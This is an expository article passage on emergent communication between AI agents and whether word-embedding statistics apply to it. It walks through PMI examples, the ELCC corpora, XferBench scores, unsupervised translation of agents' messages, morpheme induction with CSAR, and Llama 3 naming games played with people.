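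In a navigation game, the speaker may send a token at every step, and the tokens within an episode depend on one another. But if the speaker repeats one token until the listener arrives, that token's only neighbour is itself. With three equally frequent tokens, the matrix M* of Karkada and colleagues then has 1 on the diagonal and −2 everywhere else. The resulting vectors form the corners of an equilateral triangle, so Word2Vec would place all the tokens at equal distances, as one-hot vectors do.

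The Emergent Language Corpus Collection (*ELCC*; Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) gathers messages from published systems for other researchers to analyse. It excludes systems whose episodes consist of a single one-token message, such as that of Tucker and colleagues (2021), because their data has little use for many research questions.

### Two tokens, and the world they describe

Now suppose each message has two tokens, R or B for red or blue, followed by C or S for circle or square. If each of the four combinations occurs 100 times, R appears 100 times beside C and 100 times beside S, and so does B. R and B never appear together. Their rows of counts are identical, so their ideal vectors are identical too. Word2Vec could learn that R and B belong to one class of token and C and S to another, rather like adjectives and nouns, but not that red differs from blue.

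Similarity of meaning needs a world in which some combinations are more common than others. Suppose the speaker describes 30 photographs, naming first the object and then the place:

| | home | garden | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| dog | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Counting each pair in both directions, as before, gives 60 pairs. The PMI of "cat" and "home" is log₂(6 × 60 / (10 × 12)) = 1.58. The PMI values with the three places are (1.58, 1.17, −0.74) for "cat", (1.32, 1.58, −0.74) for "dog" and (−1, −0.42, 2.26) for "car". The distance from "cat" is therefore 0.49 to "dog" and 4.27 to "car".

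The agents are the same in both examples. The second works because cats and dogs appear in the same places, and sampling every combination equally often removes that information. Whether the distributional hypothesis holds therefore depends on the game's inputs as well as its messages.

Some evidence suggests that longer invented messages are not random strings. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) compared agents' messages of up to 30 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 40, with 25 random codes that had the same average length and token frequencies. The agents' messages favoured certain pairs of adjacent tokens significantly more than the random codes did, so a token's neighbours carry some information. The comparison doesn't show that this information concerns meaning.

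### 73 collections of messages

ELCC contains 73 collections, or corpora, from seven systems. Four of the systems are discrimination or reconstruction games or variants of them, two are navigation games, and one is the party game Werewolf, in which players discuss whom to vote out. The table shows how much the corpora vary. Entropy is the average number of bits a token carries, which would be 3.3 for ten equally frequent tokens.

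| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 48,616 | 110,000 | 42,977,805 |
| Different tokens used | 2 | 10 | 902 |
| Entropy of a token (bits) | 0.36 | 2.80 | 6.60 |
| Entropy of a token, given the one before | 0.06 | 1.41 | 6.29 |

For any one corpus, subtracting the last row from the row above it gives the average PMI of adjacent tokens. The medians of the two rows differ by 1.4 bits, which suggests that adjacent tokens often carry a good deal of information about each other. Some of this information is trivial, because messages in many corpora end in a run of identical end markers, and a navigating agent may repeat itself for many steps.

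The small vocabularies of invented languages are another obstacle. With ten tokens, the table of co-occurrence counts has only 100 entries and one-hot vectors have only ten positions, so there is hardly anything to compress. These languages also lack extra words like the seasonal ones that kept the months' embeddings in a circle.

Nobody appears to have trained Word2Vec or GloVe vectors on the messages of artificial agents. The closest work is *Comparing Fifty Natural Languages and Twelve Genetic Languages* (2016), which ran skip-gram on human languages and on genetic sequences. The method therefore works on strings that aren't words, but those strings did not come from a game between agents. In 2021 Tucker and colleagues described their work as a first step towards connecting invented communication with word embeddings. They suggested that researchers could study agents' tokens with the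 techniques they use on word vectors, which is easier when the tokens already have positions in a space. They also warned that such techniques had found reinforced biases in word embeddings, and that designers should take similar care with invented tokens.

### Pretraining a language model on invented text

Researchers have instead trained whole language models on invented messages. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, used this to measure how much an invented language resembles human ones. The benchmark works as follows:

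1. A small version of the language model GPT-2, with about 65 million weights, learns to predict the next token in 15 million tokens of the invented language. Shorter corpora repeat until they fill the quota.
2. The program replaces the model's embedding table, and the matching layer at its output, with random values.
3. The model trains on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text in a human language, and the program measures its prediction error on new text.
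4. Steps 2 and 3 apply to ten languages, including Basque, Japanese and Urdu. The average error is the score, and lower is better.

The error is a cross-entropy, the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

| Text used in step 1 | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (the best human language) | 5.18 | 178 |
| Hindi (the worst human language) | 5.25 | 191 |
| Best invented language | 5.30 | 200 |
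| Artificial nested brackets | 5.34–5.36 | 209–213 |
| Five other invented languages | 5.36–5.38 | 213–217 |
| None | 5.43 | 228 |
| Random tokens | 5.50 | 245 |

Pretraining on the seven human languages improved the score by an average of 0.22 compared with no pretraining. The best invented language achieved 60 per cent of that gain, and the others between a quarter and a third. The invented languages therefore contain something useful, but the output of a simple program that writes balanced brackets, where every opening token has a matching closing one, did as well as most of them.

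The best invented language came from a discrimination game with 12 attributes of 8 values each, 100 possible tokens and messages of up to about 30 tokens. A reconstruction game with the same vocabulary and message length scored 5.36. This is weak evidence about the two objectives because the reconstruction agents never learned their game properly, naming only 24 per cent of the attribute values correctly, against 13 per cent for guessing.

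Step 2 matters most for word embeddings because XferBench keeps everything except the vectors, whereas Kim's sentence classifier reused pretrained vectors. XferBench's scores reflect what the model's layers learned about using context, so they can't show whether the vectors for two invented tokens with similar meanings ended up close together.

Boldt and Mortensen checked the benchmark against English-to-French translation, where its scores correlated with translation quality at −0.75 to −0.84. The correlations are negative because lower benchmark scores are better. When they trained only the embedding layers on the translation task, the model pretrained on the best invented language scored 24.7 on chrF, which measures character overlap with a human translation on a 100-point scale. Models pretrained on French and Chinese scored 31.4 and 22.2, and a model without pretraining scored 4.3. But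 in a run with less translated text and a lower learning rate, pretraining on any invented language except the best gave worse results than no pretraining.

Random tokens did worse than no pretraining on the benchmark itself. Boldt and Mortensen point out that a perfectly regular code for attributes drawn at random, with one token for each value, uses all its tokens equally often and so looks much like random text. The code for red and blue shapes is one example. Researchers prize such codes for their shared parts, but the codes may therefore make very poor training text.

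### Searching for the most human-like invented language

Most designers choose the settings of a game by habit. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen used a search program to choose them for an ordinary discrimination game, aiming for the best XferBench score. Over four rounds, the program tried 1,171 combinations of settings such as vocabulary size, message length and learning rate. To save time, it used only the Danish score, which predicts the full score very well.

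The three best invented languages beat every earlier one and also beat Hindi, but they scored well below the other human languages in the comparison. The comparison puts Hindi at a disadvantage, because the tokenizer needs about 2.1 million tokens for a passage that takes 900,000 in French and 470,000 in Mandarin, so a model with a fixed quota of tokens sees much less Hindi. When Boldt and Mortensen split the text by characters instead, Hindi, French and Mandarin scored alike.

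They looked for statistics that predict the score in a separate set of 411 randomly chosen settings:

| Statistic | Correlation with the score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the tokens | −0.57 | 32% |
| Success in the game | −0.40 | 16% |

More varied messages and more successful agents thus go with better scores. Languages with low entropy almost always score badly, but high entropy doesn't guarantee a good score. When the program searched directly for high entropy, it found languages that were good but clearly worse than those it had chosen by the benchmark. In ELCC, entropy also correlated strongly with the score, but success in the game did not. The worst corpus there came from agents that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time while repeating the same two tokens. Entropy, the best known predictor of the score, doesn't depend on the order of tokens, so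 it doesn't measure co-occurrence.

The best settings allowed a vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens, of which the agents used about 1,000. Only one of the systems in ELCC uses more than 70 tokens. Even these large languages lack the long tail of rare words found in human languages. In human text, frequency falls steadily from the most common word to the rarest, but the agents used their more common tokens about equally often and the rest almost never. Boldt and Mortensen expected this because the objects the agents described were all equally likely.

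Because of a programming mistake, the agents received each attribute as a plain number instead of a one-hot vector. They had no apparent trouble with the game.

### Translation without paired examples

A dictionary or a set of translated sentences would make an invented language much easier to read. In the VQ-VIB experiments, for example, Tucker and colleagues had tokens and English names for the same photographs. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated invented languages without such pairs.

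Their agents played a discrimination game with photographs from MSCOCO, which has five English captions for each picture. Each message had six tokens from a vocabulary of 64, then an end marker. The researchers put the messages and captions into separate sets, with nothing to link a message to its photograph's captions. They took a language model already trained on a large amount of English text and continued its training on both sets, which gave messages and captions a shared embedding space.

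The last step uses back-translation. The system turns an English caption into an invented message, turns that message back into English, and learns from the difference between the result and the original. It does the same starting from invented messages. It also learns to repair sentences with missing or shuffled words.

The researchers varied the method for choosing the other candidates in the game. They scored each translation against all five captions and kept the best match. The last column shows how well the translation fitted the photograph, as scored by another model, CLIP.

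| Other candidates | Right choice out of 10 | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| any photographs | 80% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| same category (another giraffe) | 71% | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| related category (a cow for a giraffe) | 77% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| each from a different category | 78% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| untrained agents | 14% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The same system scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, though it had far fewer of them to learn from. Real English captions have a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations close less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents' score and that of real captions. These translations tend to name the main object and then add details that are not in the picture, such as a computer mouse beside a laptop.

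This is the best evidence that invented messages have usable statistics, because the system had only the two sets of text to compare. It is less clear how much of this evidence concerns individual tokens. Between 93 and 99 per cent of the messages in the test also occurred in the agents' training, so a translator could treat a whole message as one long word and match common messages with common captions. Some messages hardly have separate parts. One repeats a single token, and the system translated it as "A man riding a skateboard down a street", which was close to the real caption. Skip-gram would learn little from that message except that the token occurs next to itself.

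Untrained agents are also a weak comparison, since their messages describe nothing. Shuffling the translations among the photographs would be a stronger one, because a system that always writes a typical caption will match some pictures by luck. Levy and colleagues also found that agents trained from different random starts produced unrelated languages, so every new pair of agents needs its own translator.

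### Finding the words inside a message

Word2Vec requires text that is already divided into words. Researchers usually treat each token of an invented language as a word, but a token may be more like a letter. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents CSAR, a program for finding morphemes, the smallest parts of a message that have their own meaning.

CSAR takes a list of messages and the attributes each one describes. Suppose "s" describes a square, "st" a square with a cross in it, and "ct" a circle with a cross in it. The program computes the mutual information between every piece of message and every set of attributes. This measure resembles PMI, but it links tokens with meanings instead of with their neighbours. The piece "t" occurs exactly when there is a cross, so the two match strongly. Other pairs also match, and the program has rules for ties.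 CSAR records "t" with the cross and deletes the pair from the data, which leaves "s" for a square twice and "c" for a circle. It then repeats the search until nothing remains.

On made-up languages whose morphemes were known, CSAR did much better than older methods at matching pieces with meanings. In English words, it found that a final "ed" marks the past tense. Boldt and Mortensen then ran it on five invented languages:

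| Game | Pieces found | Average tokens per piece |
|---|---|---|
| Four attributes with four values each | 223 | 3.1 |
| Eight yes-or-no attributes | 156 | 2.1 |
| Pictures of shapes, three versions | 351 to 1,124 | 1.5 to 1.9 |

The first game has only 16 attribute values, so a language with one form for each would need 16 forms. The agents instead had many ways to say the same thing. In all five languages, the form was harder to predict from the meaning than the meaning was from the form. Boldt and Mortensen explain that the games penalise ambiguity but not redundancy.

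The pieces average three tokens, so most of a token's nearest neighbours belong to the same piece. Running Word2Vec on such messages would be like running it on the letters of English, where it would learn spelling before anything about meaning. One could run it on the pieces instead, but that would require knowing the meanings first, which Word2Vec doesn't need for human text.

CSAR never revises an early choice, so one mistake can cause errors in later steps. It also did worse with few messages or with pieces that overlap. Nobody knows the true morphemes of an invented language, so there is no direct way to check the morphemes CSAR finds in one.

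### Language models that invent words

A large language model already has word statistics before it starts to play a language game. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had people and copies of Meta's Llama 3 70B play the same discrimination game. The objects were 27 combinations of shape, colour and number, each with an arbitrary starting name made of syllables, such as "watopo" or "pikuku". Players learned 15 of the names, then played four rounds in which they took turns naming an object that the partner had to pick out of four. They could change the names as they played.

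There were 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs. The pairs of people succeeded 52 per cent of the time in the first round and 80 per cent in the last. The pairs of models coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving. The mixed pairs reached 66 per cent, and nine of the 15 people in them believed that their partner was human. Success rose with topographic similarity in all three conditions.

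Pairs of models reused names more often than pairs of people did, and their names were longer. In the final test, 62 per cent of the models' names were unique, against 84 per cent of the people's. The languages of mixed pairs were closer to human ones than to model ones. In an earlier study by the same group, *Searching for Structure* (2024), pairs of models also made an unstructured vocabulary more regular. Passing the vocabulary on to new learners made it easier to learn but strengthened the models' habits that people don't share.

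Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not change Llama's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so it broke each invented name into tokens that the model already had. For example, "pikuku" might become "pi", "ku" and "ku". Each token has a row in the embedding table, which the model learned from a vast amount of human text, so two names that both contain the token "ku" share a row before the game begins. The names are therefore not equally far apart at the start, and some of the distances between them come from text unrelated to the game.

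The game doesn't alter these rows either, because the researchers put the current names and objects into the model's prompt and left its weights alone. Only the spelling of the names could evolve. The descriptions of the objects also used ordinary English words such as "colour" and "orange". Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that this setup may make the task easier, because the model only has to link known words with known pieces of names. It is closer to the 2021 image game, where the tokens came from a language model, than to games whose agents start with random vectors. Language models also play the discrimination game of *From Signals to Structure*, and any model that writes its messages in its existing tokens inherits the geometry of those tokens in the same way.
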